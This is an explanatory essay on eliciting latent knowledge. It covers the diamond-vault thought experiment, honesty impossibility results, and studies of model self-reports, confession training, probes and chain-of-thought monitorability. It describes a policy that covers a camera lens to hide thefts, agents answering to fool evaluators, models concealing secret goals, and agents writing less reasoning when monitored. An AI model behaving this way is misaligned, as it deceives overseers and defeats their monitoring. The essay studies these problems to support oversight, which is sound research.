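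Training may even favour the simulator, because it can be simpler than the translator. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. In their version, people see only how many cells are on in each large block, and think in terms of objects, such as one that moves diagonally. A translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each object, while a simulator needs only the people's rules for how objects behave, so the simulator's advantage grows with the size of the patterns.

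The report considers many ways to make training prefer the translator, such as penalising complex or slow reporters, and for each describes a case in which it could fail. The Alignment Research Center then held a contest in early 2022, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. One idea was to reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state, since a simulator gives the same answers whenever the video is the same. But a reporter could vary its answers without being more honest, by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that a person would find consistent with the video.

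Researchers still use the distinction. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses it to introduce a method that trains a language model under oversight of varying quality, so that developers can later ask for the behaviour that would suit an ideal evaluator.

### What accurate prediction requires

A reporter can reveal only what the system already knows, so Christiano and colleagues need a reason to think the predictor knows about the tampering. They argue that without this knowledge, the predictor "couldn't have accurately predicted what the camera would show".

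Suppose a thief is about to take the diamond, and a mechanical arm can hold a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera. The camera will show an empty pedestal if the arm stays still and a diamond if the arm moves. A predictor that is right in both cases must contain something that distinguishes them. It might be a rule as crude as "once the arm is in this position, the picture stops changing", which doesn't mention photographs or thieves. But even that rule is information about tampering, because it implies that the picture no longer depends on the room.

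The argument less directly supports the claim that the predictor knows where the diamond is. With the photograph in place, the video will be the same whether or not the diamond is behind it. The predictor needs to keep track of the diamond because it also has to predict what would happen after other actions, such as removing the photograph. The argument is therefore strongest for a predictor that is accurate about many sequences of actions, including new ones.

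### A vault policy without a predictor

Christiano and colleagues mention in a footnote that a realistic system might also train a policy or a value function to guide its search. Overseers would want to elicit knowledge from those networks too, but they "don't believe that this complication changes the basic picture". That is reasonable for the system Christiano and colleagues describe, because overseers can still question its predictor about any plan.

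According to a later footnote, the problem also carries over "almost verbatim" to model-free agents, and to any other system that has acquired some "knowledge" that helps it do well in training. This is right, since overseers want honest answers from these systems too. But the argument for attributing knowledge doesn't apply to a policy, because a policy makes no predictions whose accuracy would need explaining.

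To see what changes, suppose the vault has a policy and no predictor. The policy observes the camera image, a pressure mat inside the door and some motion sensors. It earns 1 if the camera shows a diamond throughout the night and 0 otherwise, and it loses 0.1 if it moves anything. It can do nothing, lock an inner gate that stops 7 thieves in 10, or use the arm to cover the lens with the photograph. These are the expected rewards:

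| | Do nothing | Lock the gate | Cover the lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A thief comes | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The best policy does nothing on quiet nights and covers the lens when a thief comes. Policy-gradient training could find it by trial and error. Early on, the arm moves at random, and on some nights it happens to cover the lens just after a thief has stepped on the mat. The policy gets more reward on these nights than on other nights with a thief, so training makes covering the lens more probable after the mat's signal. The network doesn't have to represent why covering the lens led to more reward.

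### Three ways to cover a lens

Networks with very different internal structures could behave identically on every training night. Suppose each has an honest reporter that can report everything the network represents and nothing else.

The simplest structure is a *bare link* from stimulus to action, in which a heavy weight on the mat makes the arm move. The reporter could indicate that there is a heavy weight on the mat and that the arm is about to move, but not that there is a thief, because nothing in the network distinguishes a thief from a crate of the same weight. It also could not indicate that the camera is about to mislead anyone.

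A *tracking state* would contain more. The network might combine the mat and motion sensor readings into a running estimate of where an intruder is, and cover the lens whenever that estimate places somebody inside. Its reporter could then report that somebody is two metres from the pedestal, and the overseers could call the police. But it could not answer "Is the camera showing what is in the room?", because the network represents the intruder's position but not how the photograph changes the camera's image. The overseers would have to notice for themselves that the intruder isn't on the screen.

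Only a network with a *causal model of the deception* fits the original argument. Such a network covers the lens because it represents that the thief will take the diamond, that the photograph will block the lens, and that the camera will then show a diamond whatever happens behind the photograph. Its reporter could say that the diamond will be gone and the camera will show a photograph of it. Even this network need not represent a person who will be fooled, because its reward comes from the camera. An honest reporter might therefore be unable to answer whether the policy is deceiving anyone.

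Experimenters could tell these networks apart, but only if they already suspected the arm. They could put a crate on the mat, which would set off the bare link but perhaps not the tracking state. They could also let the policy see somebody swap the photograph for a blank card. Only the network with the causal model could then be expected to stop using the arm before further training.

In practice, a reporter would still give answers when the policy lacks the relevant information. If developers trained it to answer questions about the diamond, it could learn to infer the answers from the camera image and the policy's action. A correct answer about tampering would then be useful, but, as with a powerful probe, it would not show that the policy knew about it.

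### Situations that call for the same action

The bare link can earn the maximum reward because the policy needs to distinguish two situations only if they call for different actions. Suppose that on some nights a cleaner comes in and stands in front of the pedestal. The camera loses sight of the diamond, so doing nothing earns 0 and covering the lens earns 0.9, as with a thief. More generally, a policy can treat situations *s*₁ and *s*₂ as one, at no cost, if some action is best in both:

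$$\arg\max_a Q(s_1,a)\;\cap\;\arg\max_a Q(s_2,a)\neq\varnothing$$

This assumes that no later decision depends on the difference either. A value function can also treat the two nights alike, because both are worth 0.9. A predictor has to distinguish them because, if the arm stays still, the screen will show an empty pedestal after a theft, whereas the diamond will reappear when the cleaner eventually walks away.

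Covering the lens is harmless on a night when the cleaner comes but helps conceal a theft when the thief comes. If the policy is in the same internal state on both nights, an honest report of that state will be the same too. Training can thus select harmful behaviour without giving the policy anything that marks it as harmful. The network lacks the information that would explain why the behaviour is rewarded, which is in the vault and the reward rule.

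Christiano and colleagues list some informal signs that a system knows a fact, and the vault policy shows only some of them. One sign is that a feature of the system's computation reliably correlates with the fact, and that this correlation helps the system do well in training. The bare link shows this sign for the fact that somebody has come in, since the mat signal correlates with visitors and responding to it earns reward. Another sign is that the system understands how people talk about such things, which no network without language can do. The signs are not meant as necessary conditions, so lacking one doesn't imply that the policy knows nothing. However, they fit a system that could answer questions but doesn't, and the bare link can't answer questions at all.

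### Whether broad competence closes the gap

The best reply is that this policy is simpler than the ones overseers worry about. If it also had to pursue other goals, such as showing the diamond to a visitor in the morning, it would have to lock the gate against the thief but let the cleaner finish, so it could no longer treat them alike. To cope with a second camera or a missing photograph, it would need something that reflects what covering the lens does. The theorems about world models support this reply, since they show that a sufficiently general agent's choices carry information about how its environment works.

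Trial and error can reinforce only tampering that the policy has already tried, so overseers have some chance to catch it during training. If a system carries out a complicated new deception correctly on its first attempt, it probably worked out what would happen rather than learning the deception by trial and error. In that case, it has a prediction for a reporter to translate.

The reply is strong for actions that draw on a system's general competence. But the theorems cover only recoverable information, and a broadly competent system can also have narrow habits. A language-model agent running the vault could have learned from reward to cover the lens, without connecting this habit to what it had read about cameras and thieves.

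When asked, such an agent could perhaps infer that the picture is misleading, since it is covering the lens and a covered lens doesn't show the room. The question would then have produced new knowledge, as in Stich's example of the photographs, rather than a report of what had guided the arm. That would be just as good for overseers who want to know about the diamond, but less help to those who want to know what else the habit might lead to.

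### A proof about honest answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe the environment with a causal model, which consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and probabilities for each effect. One model, *M*\*, describes the world as it is, and another, *Mᴬ*, describes it as the agent takes it to be. The agent observes some variables *o*, receives a question about a variable *Y*, and answers with a value *y*.

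The answer is *truthful* if *Y* really has the value *y*. It is *honest* if the agent considers no other value more probable:

$$\Pr_{M^A}(Y=y\mid o)\;\ge\;\Pr_{M^A}(Y=\hat y\mid o)\quad\text{for every value }\hat y$$

Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes. When the linesmen correctly report that a goal was onside, the referee rules it out, making a call that is honest but not truthful.

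An honest answer in this sense can leave out information that the vault's overseers would want. If an agent thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that something is covering the lens, its honest answer to "Is anything covering the lens?" is just "no". Friedl and colleagues chose this definition partly because today's language models usually assert facts instead of reporting probabilities.

They call an agent *robustly capable* if it acts as well as possible under every change to the environment's probabilities. They first prove that, under certain conditions, truthful and honest answers are the same for an agent that is capable enough and observes enough to identify the right answer. This suggests training for honesty by rewarding true answers, but developers can reward only what an evaluator believes to be true.

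If the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent becomes dishonest. Suppose an evaluator marks 1,000 answers and predictably gets 10 wrong. An agent that says what it believes scores at most 990, while one that says what the evaluator will believe can score 1,000.

The main theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. An agent that aims to say what is true and one that aims to say what the evaluator will believe both get a perfect score in training, because their answers differ only where the evaluator would be wrong. So a training method that is *indifferent* between robustly capable agents may produce the one that simulates the evaluator.

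The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. "Indifferent" means that, for all the developers know, training could produce either agent. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of honesty but doesn't show that honesty is unlikely. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine the agent's internals, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide feedback. They add to the 2021 report a proof that even perfect feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee honesty by itself.

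The definition of honesty also assumes that the agent has a causal model, and that this model uses the same variables as the real one. The overseers' question about the diamond must therefore refer to something in the agent's model. Friedl and colleagues justify the first assumption with Richens and Everitt's causal theorem. But a model that an outsider can recover need not be one that the agent consults, and the theorem's restriction to decisions that don't affect the environment excludes covering a lens. (The main impossibility proof doesn't need this restriction, because it is enough that a capable agent which simulates the evaluator could exist.)

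| Policy | Can it answer questions? | Is it robustly capable? | Does it have a causal model in shared variables? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | No | No, its entries suit one environment | No |
| Network trained for one reward | No | Not in general | Possibly, but the training doesn't require one |
| Goal-conditioned policy | No, though it can take on new goals | Not in general, since new goals are not new environments | A model may be recoverable, but perhaps not in the overseers' terms |
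| Language-model agent | Yes | No, though it adapts to many changes | Plausibly for much that it can describe, less so for habits learned from reward |

None of the four meets all the assumptions, though the language-model agent comes closest. If a policy has no model of its own, its answers are neither honest nor dishonest under the definition, so the theorem is not evidence that the policy is hiding something.

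### Attempts to define what a system knows

Christiano and colleagues did not define knowledge formally. They argued that researchers could start with cases where a system obviously knows a better answer than the one it gives, and leave the debatable cases until a method handled all the obvious ones. But researchers studying a policy that predicts nothing would have to start with the debatable cases.

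Abram Demski, who studies the theory of rational agents, tried to define knowledge. Under the loosest of his definitions, a system knows anything that correlates with its internal state. A system that has registered how a row of dominoes stands would then also "know" how they will fall, even if working that out would take far more calculation than the system ever does.

Demski's intermediate definition limits the calculation. It asks for a program that reads a record of the system's computation and reports the fact. The program may decline to answer, but whenever it does answer it must be right. If its length is *K* and its running time is *T*, the system has *L-knowledge* of the fact when

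$$K+\log T<L$$

Demski compares two people who own a book about a fast sorting method. One has a readable copy and can look the method up and use it, so in a practical sense they know how to sort quickly. The other has an encrypted copy and does not know how, although the book contains the same information.

The strictest definition requires a system to know that it knows. Demski did not find a way to formalise this, but thought it might be enough for detecting deception, since deceiving people about something requires knowing that you could have told them the truth.

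These definitions give very different results for the bare link. A very short program could read the command to the arm and report, "Something is about to cover the lens." If the arm never fails, the program is always right, so the policy has L-knowledge of the tampering. But the programmer supplied the connection between the command and the lens, and nothing in the network represents it. Demski accepts some such over-attribution, because a reporter that tells overseers more than the system knows does no harm. By the strictest definition, the bare link knows nothing about the tampering.

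One of the vault report's authors preferred a criterion based on use, by which a model knows the value of a variable if it behaves differently depending on that value in order to do better in training. By this criterion, the bare link knows whether something heavy has come in, because it moves the arm only then. But it doesn't know whether the visitor is a thief or a cleaner, or whether the diamond is still there, because it does the same thing in either case. So even by this author's criterion, a policy could lose the diamond every time a thief comes without any latent knowledge of the loss.

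Demski also entered the contest, proposing to test reporters by intervention. As the Alignment Research Center describes it, the developers change the predictor's state as little as possible until the reporter's answer to one question changes. They then rerun the later parts of the prediction and check whether the other answers change sensibly. For example, if the answer to "Is there a thief?" changes from yes to no, the reporter should now say that the diamond will stay on its pedestal. Rerunning the bare link would only keep the arm still, so the developers would have no altered future whose details they could check.

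### Translations that come too cheaply

Another objection is that even a reporter that really translates may mistranslate. Its trainers supply a set of answers, and training searches for a way to match words to parts of the network that makes those answers true. But a set of sentences can usually be made true by many different interpretations, and in a large network one of them might match "diamond" to a feature that has nothing to do with diamonds.

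This can easily happen. Suppose a network has 1,000 units that are on or off at random, and the trainers have 20 yes-or-no answers. Consider only translations of the form "the answer is yes if an odd number of these three units are on". There are about 166 million sets of three units, and each has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of matching all 20 answers, so about 158 will match by luck. With 40 answers, probably none would match.

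Training a reporter on more answers doesn't help when two readings of a signal agree in every training case. The vault policy covers the lens whenever somebody comes in, so "somebody is in the vault" and "the camera is about to mislead us" are true on the same nights. A reporter could translate the mat signal either way and be right every time until the arm jammed. A predictor gives us more ways to separate the two readings, because it also has to represent what happens when somebody comes in and the arm stays still.

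The objection's proponent suggests training reporters on the judgements of experts who study the network's internal structure, preferably starting early in training, while the network is still simple. But Christiano and colleagues see the same danger in interpretability. When a human concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the network, a reporter can easily invent the structure that the experts are looking for.

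### Knowing whatever a policy could know

Paul Christiano also proposed a goal that overseers could meet without deciding what a system really knows. *Towards formalizing universality* calls a question-answering system *ascription universal* if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. Beliefs can be ascribed to a computation in many ways, such as by feeding it encoded questions and treating its outputs as answers, or by asking which beliefs would make its choices sensible. A universal overseer would know at least as much as the computation under any reasonable ascription, so people who had heard the overseer's view would have no reason to trust the computation's instead.

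In the vault example, this standard requires more than an honest reporter. Someone who treats the policy's choices as sensible would ascribe to it the belief that covering the lens brings more reward than locking the gate. The overseer would have to know that covering the lens brings more reward, even if the network only links observations to actions and doesn't represent this fact. The overseer could then investigate why and discover that the reward depends on the camera's picture.

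The weak point is the word "reasonable". If we ascribe knowledge generously enough, a combination lock knows the prime factors of its number, and no overseer could know everything that could be ascribed to every machine in this way. Christiano treated the definition as provisional and thought the right one would depend on its use. It is also unclear whether any overseer made up of people and their AI assistants could meet the standard. Such an overseer would fail if some kinds of reasoning work but are impossible for people to understand.

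### Whether debate can use unspoken knowledge

The same uncertainty affects *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. A debater can sense something accurately without being able to give reasons, as Brogaard's chick sorters do. If one debater says a chick is male and the other says it is female, the judge learns little from the exchange.

Debate can still make some use of such knowledge if the judge can check results. A debater with a good record on past chicks deserves some trust about the next one. A debater could also use its unexplained sense to choose a test. In the vault, it might suspect the picture without knowing why and suggest turning the pedestal. If the diamond on the screen doesn't turn, the judge has evidence that anyone can understand. But somebody has to be able to run the test or find out later who was right, which isn't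 possible in the hardest cases for elicitation.

Christiano and colleagues conclude that debate does not solve their problem, even if researchers can overcome its other weaknesses. Training can find useful patterns faster than a team of people and assistants can discover and explain them, so a predictor may rely on something that no debater can put into an argument. They also imagine two AI systems debating which future would be better for a person. That debate "bottoms out" in elicitation, because each side must support its predictions by asking the predictor what will happen.

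The vault policy has no predictor to ask. Two copies of the policy could not debate, since they can only move things in the vault. Two language models could debate the policy, but they would have to get their evidence from its network, its training record and tests of how the arm affects the picture.

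## Experiments that ask models about what they have learned implicitly

A policy that only moves an arm can't answer questions, so researchers have used language models to study the gap between what a system does and what it can say about it. They usually *fine-tune* a model, which means continuing its training on a small set of examples. The examples show a habit without describing it, and the researchers then ask the model to describe the habit.

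These experiments provide little evidence about policies that can't answer questions. A language model already has words and concepts for risk or faulty code from pretraining, so fine-tuning may only have to link a new habit to one of them. A steering network has no such words or concepts. Most of the habits in these experiments also came from imitating examples, not from reward. Failures are better evidence about such policies than successes are, because if a model that has read many descriptions of a procedure still can't describe how it carries out that procedure, a network without language is unlikely to do better.

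### Describing a habit learned from examples

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of behaviour such as choosing risky options. The examples never called the choices risky, and the training did not teach the models to describe themselves. Yet when the researchers asked one model how it tended to choose between two lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking", according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites another of their models, which had learned to write insecure code and said, "The code I write is insecure."

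*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of these experiments with smaller models. In the risk task, a model learned to prefer a 50 per cent chance of a large reward to a smaller certain one. In the code task, it learned to write programs with security flaws. In a word game called Make Me Say, it learned to get the other player to say a secret word, "ring" or "spring", without using the word first. The researchers then asked each model about its habit in several ways, such as having it rate its appetite for risk from 0 to 100 or pick the secret word from a list of ten.

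They also wanted to know how small a change to the model would be enough. Fine-tuning often leaves the original parameters *W* of a layer alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. In the smallest possible version, the layer turns its input *x* into

$$h = Wx + \alpha\,B\,(Ax)$$

Here *Ax* is a single number, α is a fixed scale, and *B* is a list of numbers that defines one direction in the space of activations. The adapter can therefore only add more or less of that direction. Bozoukov and colleagues also tested replacing the adapter with one fixed vector added to the activations. They had trained this vector to make the example responses more probable.

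| What the researchers added to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large adapters in every layer | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| The smallest adapter, in one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| One fixed vector | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

Each percentage is the share of answers that showed awareness of the habit. The percentages for the smallest adapter come from the best layer for each task, so they may be slightly too high.

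The last row matters most because a vector trained on the behaviour alone also produced the self-description, which suggests that one internal state caused both. But a common cause doesn't require the model to represent itself. The vector might just push everything the model writes towards risk, as the amplified bridge feature led Claude to claim that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. One of the questions, "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", itself offers a risky option. A good control would be to ask the model about somebody else. If the vector also made it describe a cautious person as a risk-taker, its answers would not be about itself.

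Bozoukov and colleagues did run a control that rules out a cruder explanation, that the vector makes a model admit to anything. They trained one model separately on the risk task and the code task, then swapped the vectors. With the wrong vector, only 10 to 22 per cent of its answers showed awareness of the habit. The two vectors also pointed in almost unrelated directions. Apparently the model had no general faculty of self-knowledge and described each habit through a separate mechanism. An overseer who hears a model describe one habit correctly therefore can't assume that it could describe its others.

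Dillon Plunkett and colleagues found evidence that is harder to explain away. They fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o to make choices using randomly generated weights. For example, a model might have to weigh a flat's price twice as heavily as its size. The models could then report the weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices. Neither a general push towards one idea nor a guess based on what most people want would produce the right numbers.

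Models' self-descriptions can also change as their behaviour worsens and then improves. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) studied models that became broadly harmful after fine-tuning on narrow material. These models rated themselves as more harmful, and their ratings shifted back when further training repaired their behaviour. The effect was clear in models trained on trivia but weaker and less consistent in models trained on code, which often gave random or irrelevant output.

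The method works worst on the habits overseers would care most about, those that appear only in certain circumstances. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) notes that models become worse at describing a behaviour when it depends on a trigger. The grid policy, for example, lowers the load only on hot afternoons. A language-model agent with the same habit might describe itself as a careful operator, which would be accurate for most of the day but would leave out what it does on hot afternoons.

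### The sum and the explanation

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59. They found two routes that run side by side:

- One route estimates the size of the answer. It treats the sum as something near 36 plus something near 60, which comes to about 92.
- The other route handles only the last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5, which the model looks up much as a child recalls an entry in an addition table.

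Later features combine the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Even a rough estimate is enough, because any value between 90 and 100 is closer to 95 than to 85 or 105, the nearest other numbers ending in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method schools teach. It said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, but neither of the routes inside the model carries a 1.

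The method the model actually uses is a good example of tacit knowledge. The last-digit features also became active in text without a written sum, such as a citation where the model had to work out a journal's year from its volume number. The same mechanism therefore serves a family of tasks, as Martin Davies required of tacit knowledge, although the model's own account leaves it out.

Other models don't seem to add by the school method either. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a kind of helix and add them by rotation, and confirmed this with interventions. A dial with ten positions shows how rotation can produce a last digit. The digit 6 is a turn of 216 degrees and 9 is a turn of 324 degrees. Together they make 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, so the pointer stops at 5, the last digit of 15.

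Claude's explanation probably went wrong because the model learned to add and learned to explain addition from different evidence. Training rewarded it for producing the right next token after a sum, however it got there. Training also rewarded it for explaining addition the way people do, and people write about carrying the 1. No part of that training compared the explanation with the calculation. The explanation resembles the plausible theories that Nisbett and Wilson's volunteers offered for their own choices. It is false as an account of how the model got 95, although it does show why 95 is correct, and the model could follow the school method if it wrote out each step.

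The risk-seeking model knew *what* it did, in that it could describe the pattern in its choices. Claude correctly said that it was adding, but was wrong about *how*. The weights in Plunkett's study also describe what the models did, because anyone could calculate them from enough of the models' choices without looking inside. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) used reinforcement learning to make several families of models better at answering questions about their own behaviour, but likewise notes that a correct answer need not reveal the mechanism behind that behaviour.

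An agent's knowledge of its own behaviour can still help overseers a lot if it extends to situations that haven't arisen. They might ask an agent running the grid, "Would you still lower the load if the meter were accurate?" An agent that could predict its own behaviour would give a useful answer even if it knew nothing about how its network works.

### Predicting oneself better than others can

*Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data about that behaviour, and when the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. They took this as evidence of *privileged access*, meaning that a model has information about itself that is not in the training data. That information need not come from inspecting any mechanism,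 since a model might predict its answer to a question by starting to answer it.

A model can get better at predicting its own behaviour without gaining self-knowledge, though. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' self-reports with predictions based only on the average behaviour of a group of models. On one test, fine-tuning made the self-reports more accurate, but it also made the group average a better predictor, because the model's behaviour had become more typical. Only the self-reports' improvement beyond that of the group average can count as self-knowledge.

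The same work found that training a model to describe its behaviour can change that behaviour. A Gemma model hardly changed, and after one round of training its predictions nearly matched its behaviour. A Llama model changed more, and its answers partly described how it had behaved before the training. An overseer therefore has to measure the behaviour again after teaching a model to report it.

### Training a model to explain its internals

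Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried to teach models about their mechanisms as well as their behaviour. They first ran experiments on a model's internals, and then fine-tuned a copy of it to state the results of such experiments. The copy answered questions of three types:

- *What does this feature respond to?* If a direction in the activations is strong for Tokyo, New York and Paris, the right answer is "city names".
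- *What happens if we swap this activation?* The researchers might take an activation from "Rome is the capital of" and insert it while the model processes "Paris is the capital of". The copy has to predict whether the answer changes, and to what.
- *What happens if we remove this part of the input?* The model gets a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: B", and the copy has to predict its answer without the hint.

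Li, Guo and colleagues also trained a different model on the same data for the swapped activations and the hints, to find out how well one model could learn to answer questions about another. The table gives the share of questions about Qwen3-8B that were answered entirely correctly.

| Who answers | Swapped activations | Removed hints |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without training | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 64.0% | 83.4% |
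| Llama-3.1-8B after training | 54.1% | 58.1% |

Before training, the model's reports about itself were nearly useless. Hints changed its answer about half the time, but it predicted a change in only 8.6 per cent of cases. An outside model could achieve most of the improvement, since Llama got more than half of both types right. Privileged access could explain at most Qwen's further lead of 10 points on activations and 25 on hints. The lead on hints might also come from simulation, because the copy could work out the answer without the hint by trying the question itself.

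The results for features suggest that the advantage depends on how similar the explaining model is to the model it explains, and that the two need not be the same. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with existing descriptions when it explained its own features, but the earlier Llama-3-8B scored 77 on the same features. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 64, which rose to 74 after the researchers taught it to align its activations with those of the smaller model. Having similar internal representations apparently helps, so a close relative of a model could report on it.

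For questions about features and activations, the researchers also gave the explainer the relevant vector by inserting it among the input tokens, so the explainer had to translate an internal state but not find it. Its training answers came from interpretability methods, and it could learn more than those methods provided only by generalising from the answers. It did generalise to features that were not in its training data, and to whole activations instead of single features.

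A model can sometimes detect an internal state without any such training. In an experiment that *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors* also describes, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the vector for a concept to a model's activations and asked the model what it noticed. It reported the concept about 20 per cent of the time, and never reported one when he had added nothing. This is some evidence that the model can access its internal states, but the success rate was low and Lindsey had planted the state.

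### Teaching models to admit things

A model may also leave something out because it is concealing it. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, developed a training method for this case called *self-report fine-tuning*. They wrote 385 school-level questions about simple facts and used each twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one, for a total of 770 examples. They trained GPT-4.1 to give these answers and then to reply honestly when a user asked whether its last answer was true.

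They then gave the model a long task and a secret goal. In one test, it had to arrange travel for conference visitors while booking only American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more. Its instructions told it to keep the goal strictly confidential. After the task, the researchers asked whether it had a hidden objective. They scored the answers by

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where *P* is the share of confessions that were true and *R* is the share of hidden goals that the model confessed. Ordinary GPT-4.1 never confessed and scored 0. After the training it scored 0.98, and further questions brought out between 28 and 100 per cent of the details of the goal, depending on the task.

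The model's instructions stated the goal plainly throughout, so the training changed what the model would reveal without adding to what it knew. Without the training, Claude Sonnet 4 revealed up to 40 per cent of the details under questioning, and all of them when the researchers wrote the opening of its confession. In a variant of the training, GPT-4.1 learned to admit false answers that the researchers had put in the conversation, without learning to give such answers itself. It then revealed no details under later questioning in any of the four tasks. It seems to have mattered that the model was admitting to something it would do itself.

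Another variant used hard questions that the model consistently got wrong. Training it to say what it believed about its answers preserved much of the effect, while training it to say what was true mostly removed it. The honesty that spread from the school questions to the secret goals was therefore honesty in Friedl and colleagues' sense, meaning agreement with the model's own view. The training had some drawbacks. When a user contradicted the developer's instructions, the model followed those instructions in 61 per cent of cases, down from 72, and it still pursued its hidden goals as successfully as before.

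Li, Phuong and Tan acknowledge that a model which picked up a goal from examples of behaviour might pursue it without being able to put it into words. Honesty training alone would not help in that case. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) comes closer to addressing it, because it trains models to report behaviours that they learned in fine-tuning and that no prompt describes. It describes models' reports of such behaviours as unreliable without this training, and its adapters also work on kinds of behaviour they were not trained on. It leaves the question of whether this is introspection in the strict sense to future work.

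So self-report fine-tuning reaches only knowledge that a model could have stated and did not. Training on internals goes further, since Qwen could not predict the effect of a swapped activation when simply asked. The activations held the information, but the training built a translator for it, much like an outside reporter, so it is misleading to say that the training released knowledge the model already had. Shanks and St. John's information criterion also still applies, because the model learned to answer questions that its trainers could already check by experiment, and those questions could all miss a habit that depends on something else.

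### Hard problems without written working

Overseers can also monitor a model's reasoning during a task, because many language models write out a *chain of thought*, a text in which they reason before they act. Models used to struggle with difficult problems without this text, because they can do only a limited amount of calculation for each token. Writing down intermediate results let them build on those results, whereas they add 36 and 59 without writing down the working.

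This limit is receding. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The best earlier model could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes.

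Models have also become better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only under explicit instruction, so the result doesn't show how often models do it unprompted. But OpenAI found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when they know a monitor is watching. AISI still treats such monitors as a core way to stop an agent before it does harm (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). They remain most useful where misbehaviour would take long reasoning.

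Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, that models reason better without writing when their *perplexity* after pretraining is lower. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A value of 8 means it is as unsure, on average, as if it had to choose among eight equally likely tokens. Some changes to the network's architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could make models better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals. Wang, Low and colleagues call both abilities imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but expect monitoring to become harder as models improve.

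Pretraining is meant to lower perplexity, so developers can't easily avoid this effect while making better models. When GPT-6 Astra solves a problem without writing out its steps, an overseer has no working to read and can only ask afterwards how the model solved it. The model may then give a correct textbook solution that has as little to do with how it reached its answer as carrying the 1 had to do with how 95 was reached.

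## Experiments that detect unstated knowledge without asking

Overseers who can't rely on a model's own account can look for the information in its activations, watch for behaviour that the model produces in an unusual way, or build a separate system that predicts the results of the model's actions.

### Probes on models that answer wrongly

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in a question and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. For example, when asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, a model with "Bob" in its prompt would say yes if the city was in the eastern hemisphere.

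The researchers trained probes to recognise correct answers using only Alice's easiest questions, then tested them on Bob's hardest. Overseers are in a similar position because they can check a model's easy answers but not its hard ones. On Alice's questions, a probe could succeed by tracking either what is true or what the model is about to answer, and testing it on Bob's questions shows which it tracks.

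The researchers scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. On hard questions, a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers scored 0.53, and one trained on the right answers to Alice's questions scored 0.87. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, which recovers about 75 per cent of the gap:

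$$\frac{0.79-0.53}{0.87-0.53}\approx 0.75$$

When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best method recovered 89 per cent.

The addition result is unsurprising, because Bob's rule was to accept a sum whose first digit was one too high, and a model needs the true sum to apply that rule. But a model doesn't need a city's latitude to judge whether the city is in the east, and the best probe still recovered 92 per cent of the gap on the hemisphere questions. The activations therefore contained a correct answer that could be recovered but that the model apparently wasn't using, so it doesn't count as tacit knowledge behind Bob's answer.

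Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's wrong answer instead. An overseer who picked the wrong layer could therefore end up with a probe that only repeated the model's answer.

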